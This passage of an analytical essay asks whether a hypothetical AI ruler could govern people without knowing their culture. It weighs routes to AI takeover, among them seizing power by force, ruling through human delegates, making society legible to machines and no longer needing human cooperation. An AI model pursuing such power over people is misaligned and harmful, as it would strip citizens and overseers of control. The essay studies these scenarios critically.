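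In April 2025 Collins and Thorne also tested a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others goats. The host opens a different box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch, which doubles the probability of winning the car. All 20 language models they asked about the apocalyptic version recommended switching. They also received replies from 14 people and discarded four as unsuitable. The other ten people had all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat.

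The test was small, the models are old by the field's standards, and someone solving a puzzle might reasonably assume that the contestant still wants the car. Collins and Thorne expect models to do better once people have discussed the new version in print, and they would credit the discussion for the improvement. This makes their theory hard to refute, since they can explain any success the same way. Who gets the credit also matters less for a ruler than for a theory of intelligence. If an AI can adopt people's answers soon after they write them down, its subjects may not care whose intelligence produced them.

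### Whether society is too complex to model

Collins thinks that machines have had the wrong upbringing. Landgrebe and Smith think that no upbringing would help. In the second edition of their book they argue that machines will never master social interaction, and they make a parallel claim about language. Their core argument is the same as in the first edition, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay by an anonymous reader, summarises in steps:

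1. To build an AI with human-level intelligence, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces such intelligence.
2. That system, the human mind and body together, is complex and constantly changing.
3. No mathematical model can represent a complex system in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. Such an AI is therefore impossible, at least on a computer.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. An engineer can treat a clock as a separate system because nothing outside it governs how it moves. Human behaviour has no such boundary, and it can depend on the distant past. A village's response to the household tax might depend on a levy that the villagers' grandparents paid, a rumour from across the river and the collector's tone of voice that morning. An average over many cases may also not describe how any one case will develop, and new behaviour can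 appear at any time, so Landgrebe and Smith think that no sample can ever be adequate for training a neural network.

A ruler rarely needs an exact model of such a system, though they may be right that nobody can build one. The weather is also a complex system, and forecasters can say little about a particular day next month, but a farmer can sensibly act on tomorrow's forecast. A tax office can likewise estimate what a province will pay without knowing what each household will do. People also master social interaction without having exact models of one another.

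The argument is stronger when events have no precedent. Predictions based on how people behaved under the old government might be of little use in the week after an AI took over, and people who heard the predictions might change their behaviour in response. But human usurpers have the same problem, so it is no reason to think a machine would do worse than a person.

The claim about language can be used to check this reasoning, because it rests on the same mathematics. According to Astral Codex Ten, Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. The reviewer thought in 2023 that language models could already handle syntax, were making progress with meaning, and might or might not learn to handle how people use language in context. Models have improved a great deal since then and can now sustain long conversations on almost any subject.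 Landgrebe and Smith can reply that this still falls short of mastery, but they then need to name something that competent speakers can do and machines cannot. For their reply to show that an AI could not rule, that ability must also be one that a ruler needs.

### The case for learning from text

One of the better arguments for the text view comes from Collins himself. He uses the term interactional expertise for fluency in a group's language that a person gains through immersion in its talk, without taking part in its practices. Collins, a sociologist, learned to talk about gravitational waves so well that he twice passed an imitation game, a test in which he had to answer questions as a physicist would. Baum (2020) notes in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of one of Collins's books, that the physicists could not tell him from one of their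 own. Collins also points out that people born with severe physical disabilities can become completely fluent, so he thinks Dreyfus exaggerated the importance of the body.

If language can replace practice to this extent, a ruler can know how farmers and mourners see things without having farmed or mourned. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict relied on a similar hope when she studied Japan from a distance during the Second World War.

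But Collins acquired his fluency over many years of conversation with physicists who could tell him when he was talking nonsense. The text view holds only if reading can replace that conversation. Baum suspects that advanced AI would need only limited interaction. In his survey of experts on general AI about a decade earlier, most thought that a system could probably manage with text or voice alone, without a real or virtual body. Their answers favor Collins over Dreyfus, but they give less support to the idea that reading can replace conversation. Baum considers the matter hard to resolve.

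Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, explain why a machine might learn a lot about a culture from text. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A large model condenses recorded culture much as prices, in Hayek's account, condense news of shortages. It also lets people rearrange that culture, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor. Someone who asks a model for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. A government could likewise draw on what people have written about taxes, and have a tax decree rephrased in the idiom of each province.

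The comparison also indicates what such a government would miss. Farrell and colleagues stress that large models, like prices and official categories, leave things out. Models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Hayek made a similar complaint about statistics. A model's training data might include a great deal about how people mourn in Paris and very little about how they mourn in a valley whose inhabitants seldom write anything down.

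In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide how to behave in much the same way as a language model continues a text. It is as if a person answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? In their account, the brain combines relevant memories with current perceptions, predicts what would come next, and treats the prediction as a decision.

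In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She will probably eat the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana instead. She will do the same if she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, but that memory will also affect what she does in many other situations.

People learn what is appropriate from the approval and disapproval of others, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctioning. At first a person may have to recall a particular scolding. After enough repetition, the lesson becomes part of the network that makes the predictions, and the person acts on it without recalling any scolding. This could explain why people know how close to stand to a stranger but can't state a rule for it. On this account, the know-how that impressed Dreyfus is a learned pattern, and machines are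 good at learning patterns. AI safety researchers used to worry about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model can already predict which of the two is more likely to have an owner.

Leibo and colleagues defend their theory as a useful way of modelling people but accept that theories based on reward could account for the same facts. Even if they are right, the theory shows only that language models have suitable machinery for learning a culture. A model learns mostly from documents, whereas a child learns partly from faces, tones of voice and its own embarrassment. Leibo and colleagues also say that chatbots lack much of the context needed to behave appropriately, since they may not be told who is speaking to them or whether they are addressing one person or a crowd. They want developers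 to supply more context and let communities keep correcting their own models, so their position is somewhere between the two views.

In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that almost all human culture is made of language. Money, nations, human rights and gods depend on stories that people tell one another and believe. An AI that masters language therefore gains access to the stories that institutions rest on, and it can compose new ones. Harari thought such an AI would not need robots to fight for it, because it could use the right story to get people to fight.

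He moves rather quickly from telling stories to having people believe them. Esperanto is easier to learn than English, but comparatively few people speak it because few expect to meet anyone else who does. A banknote likewise has value only while people expect others to accept it. An AI might write a better founding myth than any nation has, but people might all keep the old one because their neighbours did. Fluency might help the AI learn what people expect of each other without helping it change those expectations.

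### What these writers would make of an AI ruler

None of these writers recommends that an AI govern people. Landgrebe and Smith believe machines will never be able to, while Harari fears they will and has called for regulation. Farrell and colleagues would say the idea rests on a misunderstanding of what present models are. They think talk of large models as superintelligent agents distracts from questions about who owns the technology and who gains from it, although they allow that an artificial system could in principle have the capacities of a human brain one day. Leibo and colleagues would like many communities to run and correct their own systems. They find the idea of a government ordering AI systems to teach the population politeness rather dystopian, and they expect people and machines to share institutions that develop from existing ones.

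Collins's reason for alarm creates a difficulty for his own view. He worries that machines will socialise people, and that those who talk to chatbots all the time might gradually adopt the values of the machines, or of whoever controls them, without noticing. He finds this more terrifying than enslavement by machines, because slaves know they are slaves and can revolt. But the machines he has in mind have had no primary socialisation. If they could reshape a society anyway, an AI might gain a good deal of power over people without first learning their culture in the way he thinks necessary.

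### Correction, conversation and upbringing

Both sides can agree that people learn norms largely by being corrected. They differ over whether correction is a special way of learning or just another source of data. Leibo and colleagues treat it as a signal that machines could also use, partly by watching people correct one another. Collins replies that correction works on adults because they acquired a grasp of truth and consistency as small children.

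Being corrected often teaches a learner more than a book does, because a neighbour who frowns is responding to the mistake the learner has just made, which may be one that no author has thought to write about. This is a good reason for an AI to interact with people, but it doesn't show that the AI has to become one of them. Correction may also make the learner care about the rule, since a child who has been scolded usually wants to be back in favour. An AI could predict exactly what would shame a villager without feeling shame itself. Its lack of shame might make it a worse neighbour, but it is not obvious that it would know the village any less well.

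Collins considers this partly a matter for experiment. According to Baum, he wants skilled judges to question machines at length on a wide range of subjects. If a machine passed for a member of a community after only reading about it, that would be strong evidence against his view. Existing tests of how well models judge norms are relevant but fall well short of this.

The correction models now get is a poor substitute for correction by a neighbour. Leibo and colleagues observe that a company may ask its raters to set aside their own reactions and apply written instructions, as a jury applies the law. A model trained this way learns the company's idea of good manners, which may not match any community's.

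A released model may talk with millions of people, and one could argue that it is then taking part in social life. Leibo and colleagues note that chatbots already push back against requests, dispute what users say and sometimes lecture them. But most of these conversations are private. The model doesn't see what the user's friends think of its answer, and a user who takes offence can leave without explaining why. Collins complained that ChatGPT forgot each exchange when it ended. An AI with a lasting memory that worked in one office for a year would come much closer to what he means by immersion, provided its colleagues spoke freely in front of it.

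The AI would also have to know whose corrections to accept. In 2016 a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to use offensive language, and Tay had no way to judge which users to trust. Collins and Thorne have a similar worry about models that learn from speech. Scientists control who may join their discussions, but a model that listened to everybody would not have that protection.

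Even so, Collins suggests that a future machine might acquire an equivalent of primary socialisation if a family brought it up, as researchers once tried with the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. It would have to understand speech and recognise objects about as well as a physically disabled child can, which he no longer considers beyond the reach of technology. He doesn't promise that this would work, but he finds it hard to see how anything else could. Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did. They think it would first need something like a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins never had.

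This concession means that even if the participation view is right and taking part is the only way to learn a culture, an AI ruler could do it if people let it in and it had enough time. Its copies could grow up in a thousand households at once and see hundreds of weddings and funerals in a year, but they would have to wait as long as a person would to find out how a family treats a widow ten years after the funeral.

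## The view that a powerful enough ruler can do without it

Tanzania's planners wanted farmers to grow more food, so not knowing why the farmers farmed as they did was a serious problem. A ruler who needed less from people could perhaps govern them with less knowledge of their culture. An AI might do this in four ways. It could force or pay people to obey, reorganise their society so that an outsider can understand it, rule through people who already know the culture, or arrange things so that it hardly needs its subjects. Most of the writers whose arguments support this view were writing about human dictators, bureaucracies or the economy, and several of them consider such a ruler dangerous.

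### Force and payment

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asks why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who robbed them and left. Olson thinks the warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, had no claim to legitimacy and that his taxes were theft. But Feng used his army to suppress other thieves, and most people in his territory apparently thought this protection was worth the taxes.

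A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, and people who expect such raids have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. If a bandit settles down and keeps the others out, he gains by taking only part of what people earn, so that they keep earning. Olson calls him a stationary bandit. He will also provide order and other public goods as long as they bring in more tax than they cost. If he takes a third of all income, he will keep spending on these goods until the last dollar raises national income by only three dollars, because one of the three comes back to him. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

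The bandit does not have to understand the people he taxes. Suppose a country would produce 100 units of income without any tax, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A rate of 40 per cent then brings in 24 units, 50 per cent brings in 25, and 60 per cent brings in 24. A ruler could find the best rate by trying several and comparing the revenue, without knowing whether people worked less at the higher rates because of exhaustion, resentment or religious objections.

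This experiment is safe only if people react gradually. If they copy their neighbours, tax collection may stop in a day, and the ruler will discover the limit only after crossing it. The economist Tyler Cowen raises a different objection in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), where he doubts that real dictators try to maximise revenue. Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power or something more idiosyncratic, and a ruler with so much at stake may keep people poor for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him. An AI's goals might be even stranger, so nobody can assume that it would care about tax revenue.

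A ruler who relies on force needs more of it than his rivals have. In the extreme case, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, no rival or coalition could resist. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the power required depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a superintelligence would now have to undermine nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But Cortés had an interpreter and many thousands of local allies, which weakens the comparison as support for ruling people without knowing their culture.

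Perhaps nobody will ever get so far ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that competitors could keep up by stealing the leader's model. But an AI that had such a lead could probably take power without knowing much about its subjects' customs.

Getting people to follow rules every day is a different problem. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that even basic functions such as keeping order and collecting taxes rely on widespread voluntary compliance. Invented figures can illustrate the scale. Suppose each person in a country of 50 million does ten things a day that a rule covers, such as paying a fare or stopping at a red light, for a total of 500 million acts a day. The table also assumes that an official can deal with 20 breaches a day and that an automated monitor judges 99 in 100 acts correctly, whether they are lawful or not.

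| Voluntary compliance | Breaches a day | Officials needed | Breaches the monitor flags | Lawful acts the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 million | 250,000 | 4.95 million | 4.95 million |
| 80% | 100 million | 5 million | 99 million | 4 million |

A government could perhaps employ 250,000 people to deal with breaches, but not 5 million, a tenth of the population. It could punish a few offenders severely and hope to deter the rest, as human states do, but deterrence becomes harder when everyone can see that most offenders escape.

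An AI might easily process 100 million cases a day, but its errors would be more of a problem. If people complied 99 per cent of the time, half of the acts the monitor flagged would be lawful. Breaking a rule would still be much riskier than keeping it, so the monitor would deter people, but someone who kept every rule would be falsely accused about once every ten days.

The errors matter most when the government is looking for something rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a system that scans a million people for ten real threats. If it is 99 per cent accurate, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The government must then ignore the alerts or spend its time harassing people who have done nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can solve this. That seems too strong, because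 with an error rate of one in a million, the same search would flag about one innocent person.

Their more persuasive argument is that a monitor might never become that accurate, because people change their behaviour once they know what it looks for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or talk in private. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets contained no forbidden words, and they worked as a protest only because everyone knew what the protesters wanted to write.

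Carnegie Endowment research (2026) describes a similar problem for online censors, who have to keep up with new puns, euphemisms and cultural references. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression also reduces the useful data available to train a censor's AI, because frightened people reveal less. He tested this with data on censorship in China. AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before, according to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), and its accuracy fell further in crises, when people showed what they really thought. More data did not easily fix the problem, though material from freer countries could help.

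A computer can detect some breaches without interpreting what people mean. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Danish system that reads licence plates and fines drivers who violate local emission standards. A computer can also detect a late tax payment. But it cannot tell a gift from a bribe, or a condolence call from a demand for money, without knowing what people there mean by them. A monitor that could do this reliably would already have much of the cultural knowledge that the ruler supposedly didn't need. The alternative is to have only rules that a machine can check without that knowledge, such as emission standards and tax deadlines.

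Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women breaking its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. By Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, the government survived the January 2026 uprising by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Iran's rulers are Iranian and presumably knew the culture well, but that knowledge did not bring them obedience, and they stayed in office by force.

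A ruler can replace some force with payment. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can share it out to keep elites and soldiers loyal. An AI that controlled productive industries could likewise pay households to keep the rules. It would still have to check that they did, and it would need to know whom to pay. It might pay a general whose officers stopped listening to him years ago. A grant to each household may also start a quarrel if people think the clan head should have received it. A very rich AI might be able to afford such mistakes, but people would have little reason to stay loyal if they began to expect the money to stop.

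### Making a society easier to read

A ruler who can enforce only simple rules might try to simplify people's lives to fit those rules. States did this long before computers, and Scott's work on legibility is largely about how they did it.

Surnames are one of his examples. In much of Europe, villagers once went by a first name and whatever the neighbours added to it, such as a father's name or a trade. This was enough for the neighbours, but a tax collector from the capital needed local help to tell one John from another, and people might not want to give it. Permanent surnames let him work from a list. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered officials to assign surnames to families from a printed catalogue.

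Land registers did something similar for fields. By custom, one family might have the right to plough a strip of land, another to graze animals on it after the harvest and a third to gather wood along its edge. The register gave each plot a boundary, an area and an owner who owed the tax. Measures also varied from place to place. Scott notes that a pint was 0.93 litres in eighteenth-century Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Once everyone used the litre, an official who had never left Paris could compare deliveries from the two places.

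These reforms changed the societies they described. A family with a customary right to graze animals could lose it if the register had no column for such rights. The state needed less local knowledge partly because it had abolished some of the customs it did not know. An AI could do the same by defining a household as everyone registered at one address and giving benefits only to those households. People would then have a reason to live that way, or at least to register as if they did.

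People may also rearrange things to suit software without being ordered to. The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* describes a New York restaurant named Thai Food Near Me, after the words people type into a search engine, and Amazon drivers who hung smartphones in trees to trick the system that allocates deliveries. In both cases people gave the software the inputs it favored, but only the restaurant's customers got anything useful out of it.

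The main objection to making a society legible is that the simplification destroys knowledge the state later needs, as it did in Tanzania. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that AI might avoid this loss. To collect statistics, a state must decide in advance what to count and then sort people into categories such as occupation or ethnic group. A neural network, which learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, can look for patterns in text, images and sensor readings without such categories. It uses learned associations instead of rules, and a constant flow of data instead of occasional surveys. The state would therefore no longer need to "flatten" society to make it legible. They give the example of a city that chose which restaurants to inspect by looking for patterns in residents' searches about symptoms of food poisoning.

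They offer these shifts as hypotheses about government in general. For the household tax, this would mean that an AI could use electricity use, purchases and movements to estimate what the people in each building could afford, without having to define a household. It might also detect arrangements that no census had recorded.

If an AI governs by patterns it finds in data, nobody may be able to explain its decisions. Amazon once trained a hiring program on past applications, and the program learned to reject women even though the company had removed the applicants' gender from the data. Törnberg and colleagues worry that people cannot argue about a category that exists only as a pattern in a network. A related complaint in the Belfer Center article is that such systems make the world legible to software but not to the person in charge. That complaint has less force if the software is in charge,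 but the people it governs still lack an explanation. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people can help to enforce a rule only if they share an understanding of what breaks it.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) argue that the new way of seeing loses information too. They call any simplified picture of something complex a coarse-graining, and count both censuses and language models as examples. A language model is least accurate in certain rare situations, and its output may not show when it is in one. The information a coarse-graining leaves out can also favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, a few broad grades of grain allowed buyers to trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse so that the mixture just qualified for a better grade, at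 the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them.

Insiders don't necessarily have a complete picture either. Farrell and Shalizi describe macaques that keep track of who could beat whom by exchanging signals of submission, which is also a coarse-graining. Villagers' impressions of one another must be selective too. Their advantage is that they have chosen to notice what helps them live together, and that a neighbour who misjudges someone will soon be told.

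Better information also would not settle all of the ruler's choices. Farrell and Shalizi mention the Work Projects Administration, a New Deal agency that had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No calculation could determine how much of one goal was worth giving up for the other. An AI could impose its own preference, but to decide as its subjects would, it would have to know what they valued.

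### Ruling through people who know the culture

An AI could keep the local tax collectors who already know when to leave a household in mourning alone, instead of learning this itself. Human rulers have often governed foreign peoples through local chiefs and officials. An AI that ruled this way would be a counterexample to the claim that the AI itself must know the culture. It would still be consistent with the view that governments need cultural knowledge, because the collectors are part of the government.

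The difficulty is what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, here the AI, employs an agent, such as a tax collector, who knows more about the job and wants different things. Suppose a district can pay 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one. In a good year the collector can report a bad harvest, send 60 and keep 40. If the AI punishes every low payment, then in a bad year he will take 100 from people who can afford only 60.

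Comparing collectors would help. If nine neighbouring districts paid in full and the tenth did not, the AI would have reason to suspect the tenth collector, though his district might really have had locusts, and the comparison would fail if all ten colluded. The AI could also auction the post for a fixed sum. The candidates know what the district can pay, and competition would push them to reveal it in their bids, so the AI would profit from their knowledge without acquiring it. But whoever buys the post for a year has the incentives of a roving bandit. Olson observes that an autocrat who expects a short tenure gains by confiscating whatever is worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. A longer term would give the collector less reason to confiscate, but more time to build a following of his own.

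A superintelligence could check the harvest by satellite, but claims about custom are harder to check. If the collector says he excused fifty households because they were in mourning, the AI can look up the deaths, but it would have to ask people whether decency required him to excuse a dead man's cousins. It could question hundreds of people separately, and it would be very good at finding contradictions in their answers. It might still learn little if they all had relatives who were behind with the tax, because they would all have the same reason to say yes.

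The same problem arises earlier, when the AI chooses its agents. It might use phone records to find a man whom people consult in disputes, and appoint him. But his influence may have depended on his having nothing to do with the government, in which case the appointment would destroy it. Small trials would show which candidates could get things done in ordinary times, but not which of them people would follow in a crisis.

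Existing governments have these problems even when ruler and officials share a culture. Farrell and Shalizi write that leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and that the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders turned to reports by language models, officials could doctor the documents the models read. Surveillance tools can also serve officials better than the rulers they work for. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that during a banking scandal in Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to protest by turning their Covid health codes red.

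Some observers expect AI to reduce the problem by replacing the human agents. The political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that a government could rely on a machine for surveillance instead of people with incentives of their own. This might work for tasks that software can do alone, but it does not help a ruler that kept its human officials for their knowledge of the culture, because dismissing them would mean losing that knowledge. Farrell and Shalizi add that officials do more than carry out orders. Officials also adjust to one another and rework their goals as they go, and an AI that replaced them with obedient copies of itself would need another way to do this.

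### A ruler that does not need its subjects

Kulveit and colleagues consider a slower change, in which no AI seizes power. They argue that states serve people's interests largely because states depend on people. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

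AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies, as rentier states fund themselves from oil. Machines could also do much of the work of soldiers and police. Truex quotes a similar point from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that autocracies need humans to carry out their orders and there are limits to how inhumane most humans will be.

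At first the result might look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections might continue, while politicians relied on AI systems for advice on what the law was and what it should be. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Citizens would have lost their influence because the state could manage without their cooperation. For the same reason, the state would lose less by misunderstanding them. If few households paid tax, for example, a levy that offended them would cost the treasury very little.

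This is hard to reconcile with Olson's stationary bandit, who looks after his subjects because they are the source of his income. If machines produced 9,900 units of income and people produced 100, schools that doubled what people produced would raise the total by only 1 per cent, and the ruler might do better to spend the money on machines. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate their neighbours, because captives could not produce enough to justify guarding them. An AI can rule because it profits from people or because it does not need them, but the less it needs them, the less reason it has to provide order and services.

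The argument also depends on machines being able to replace people almost everywhere. Until they can, a few essential groups could bring the government down by refusing to work, so the ruler would have to understand at least those groups. It also does not follow from the argument that a ruler ignorant of the culture would govern well if it wanted to. An AI that could build a clinic in a day would still have to find out why the women of a particular district would not go there.

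### Killing or bypassing people

In some accounts of AI takeover, there are no people left to govern. An AI that wanted people out of the way might kill them rather than rule them, since, as the EA Forum entry notes, domination may be much harder than destruction. It might also ignore them. In the worst economic outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

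Governing involves setting rules and getting people to follow them. An AI that killed or bypassed humanity would be catastrophic, but it would not be governing people, so it would not show that a ruler can manage without cultural knowledge. A more borderline case is an AI that confined people to certain territories, fed them and punished anyone who left. That would be very limited government, with perhaps two or three rules, and the AI might need to know almost nothing about the people inside.

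### Which tasks each route could meet

The judgements in this table assume an AI with great technical ability and little knowledge of its subjects' culture.

| Route | Taking power | Keeping power | Administering | Governing with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force and payment | Yes, with a large enough lead | Probably, while the force or money lasts | Partly: simple taxes, and rules a machine can check | No; people obey from fear or for gain |
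| Making society legible | Little help, unless it inherits the records | Some help in finding opponents | Yes, for what the records or sensors capture | Not by itself |
| Delegation | Yes, with local allies | Yes, unless the delegates turn on it | As well as the delegates do it, less what they steal | Perhaps, though people may accept only the delegates |
| Reduced dependence | Some help, since fewer people could block it by refusing to cooperate | Yes, if machines replace soldiers and police | Order and revenue, yes; useful services, only in part | No; the ruler can do without it |

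An AI would probably combine these methods. It could seize the capital by force, keep the existing tax rolls and leave the collectors in their jobs until it had machines to replace them. No combination reliably fills the last column, because people can fear a ruler, take its money and appear accurately in its records without believing that it has a right to command them.

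## The view that acceptance, not knowledge, is the obstacle

An AI might learn everything about a people and still not be accepted as their ruler, just as someone who studies a kingdom's law of succession for thirty years gains no claim to the throne. The AI might find that people think a ruler has to be human, in which case more study would not help. It could know which households not to tax, which day to collect the tax and what to call it, and people would still ask who gave a machine the right to tax them.

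### Three grounds for obedience

In *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920, the sociologist Max Weber discussed why people accept a ruler. People may obey from habit, fear or self-interest, but he thought a ruler was more secure if they also believed in his right to command. He distinguished three grounds for that belief and observed that actual governments mix them.

Under traditional authority, people obey because their ancestors did. A newly built AI can't claim this kind of authority for itself, though it might govern in the name of an old monarchy. Weber noted that traditional rulers who want to change the law have to present the change as the recovery of an old rule. An AI that had read every archive in the country would be very good at finding precedents. If it lasted three or four generations, its own rule might also become traditional.

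Weber defined charismatic authority by followers' belief that a leader has extraordinary gifts, whether or not the leader has them, so his definition doesn't rule out a machine. An AI that ended a famine might well attract devotion. But a charismatic leader has to keep succeeding, or followers may desert him.

The third ground is legal. People obey an official because that person got the office by the proper procedure and stays within its powers. This looks like the easiest ground for an AI to meet, since such officials are supposed to be impersonal. However, the law has to allow an AI to hold the office, and people have to respect that law, which they may not do if a usurper wrote it.

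### Why people comply

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi describes much tax payment as quasi-voluntary. People choose to pay, but they know that the state may punish them if they don't. They are more willing to pay when they expect the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and other people to pay their share.

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), Levi applies similar reasoning to military service. One of her cases is Canada, where French speakers resisted conscription much more than English speakers did. She attributes this partly to distrust of a government that had broken earlier promises to them. In 1942 the federal government asked voters to release it from a promise not to conscript men for service overseas. More than 70 per cent of voters in Quebec refused, while large majorities in the other provinces agreed. The government had French-Canadian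 ministers and knew why Quebec objected, but this didn't make Quebec trust it.

An AI might have a worse problem of the same kind. A promise is easier to believe if the ruler would lose something by breaking it, as when a king needs his parliament to vote him money next year. An AI that could manage without its subjects' taxes and labour would lose little by cheating them. People who realised this would have reason to distrust even an honest AI.

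The psychologist Tom Tyler studied everyday obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984 his team interviewed a random sample of 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and a year later it interviewed 804 of them again. The interviewers asked how often people broke six laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked how likely people thought they were to get caught, whether they considered each offence wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts.

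People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler accounted for the punishment they expected. Their own view of whether an act was wrong mattered even more, while the fear of getting caught mattered fairly little. Tyler used the second round of interviews to see how dealings with the police and courts had changed people's opinions. Their view of the authorities generally depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. They judged fairness by things like whether the officials had listened, seemed unbiased and treated them politely.

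Tyler's findings come from people's own reports of mostly minor offences, in one American city with human police and judges. If they carry over to an AI, it could do well on some of Tyler's tests, for example by listening to every complaint for as long as the complainant liked. But it would need cultural knowledge to pass all of them, because what counts as polite varies from place to place. The result about personal morality also suggests that an AI could get a good deal of compliance, even if no one accepted its right to rule, by making only laws that people already thought right, but it would have to know what they thought.

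### Advice and command

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether Tyler's kind of fairness extends to machines. Participants judged legal proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that it understood the litigant's point of view. If so, a long record of sound judgments might remove much of the gap.

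Public support for giving AI political power varies widely between countries. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some seats in their national parliament to an AI. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, including 66 per cent of respondents in Spain, but 69 per cent in the United Kingdom were opposed. In China 75 per cent were in favour, and in the United States 60 per cent were against. Some supporters may simply have wanted fewer politicians, rather than an AI in parliament.

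Starke and Lünich (2020) ran an experiment on decision-making in the European Union with 572 participants, who considered the existing arrangements the most democratic. But when they judged the process and its results, they rated politicians working with an AI about as highly as politicians alone. They tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

In nine studies of moral decisions in fields such as medicine, law and war, Bigman and Gray (2018) also found that people disliked letting machines decide, even when the outcome was good. Limiting the machine to giving advice made it more acceptable, but the dislike was hard to eliminate.

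All four studies predate ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed a good deal since. None of the participants had to obey an AI, and people's answers about an imaginary ruler may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a real one.

The preference for advice makes sense, because people can ignore advice and a human remains to take the blame. But the distinction between advising and deciding may not last. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), as Rost recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, but could not let it determine the sentence. Rost points out that this works as long as judges can still form an independent opinion. An official who can't judge an AI's advice, and who will have to explain himself if he ignores it and things go wrong, will probably follow it every time.

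### Whether an AI could have the right to rule

Philosophers have mostly discussed whether an AI ought to rule, which is separate from whether people would let it. John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy". *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) starts from an argument for rule by experts, which holds that if some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, those people should decide. Algorithms may soon have a stronger claim to rule on these grounds than any human expert. Danaher objects that legitimate government also requires that people can take part in decisions and understand them, which they can't do if the reasoning is opaque. He doubts that there is a good solution, because keeping algorithms out of government would mean giving up real benefits, and he is not confident that people could make the algorithms intelligible or improve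 their own minds enough to keep up.

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that whoever exercises power through opaque systems owes an explanation to the whole political community, not only to the person affected, so that the community can judge whether the right body is using the power in the right way. An AI could therefore give each household a clear account of its tax bill and still fail Lazar's test if the public couldn't find out who had authorised the tax or how the AI had decided on it.

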